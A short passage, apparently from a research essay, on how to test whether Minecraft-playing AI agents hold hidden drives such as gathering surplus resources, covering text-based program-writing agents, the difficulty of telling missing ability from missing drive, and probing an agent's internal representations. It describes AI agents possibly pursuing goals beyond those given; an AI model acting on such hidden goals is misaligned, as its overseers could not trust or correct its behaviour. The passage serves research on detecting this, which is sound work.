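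The result might not carry over to newer Minecraft agents. Those in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* don't see the screen, so the colour of a villager under leaves could not mislead them. They read text about their position, health and inventory, and they act by writing short programs, half of which ran for more than 33.5 seconds. A single instruction in such a program can be to mine all the iron ore within 16 blocks, so one decision could produce a large surplus. Researchers would have to examine why the agent chose that distance as well as count the ore.

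A negative result would also have limits because, as Arghal and colleagues point out, an agent that consistently fails to pursue a goal may only lack the ability. STEVE-1 can't build a tower without help, so it may be too limited to act on a drive even if it had one. Arghal and colleagues combined their maze tests with *probing*, in which they trained a small model to read information such as the agent's position or planned moves from the network's internal activity. Researchers could similarly check whether a Minecraft agent's network represents distant or hidden wood while the agent's goal is to look at the sky, and whether altering that representation changes where the agent walks.
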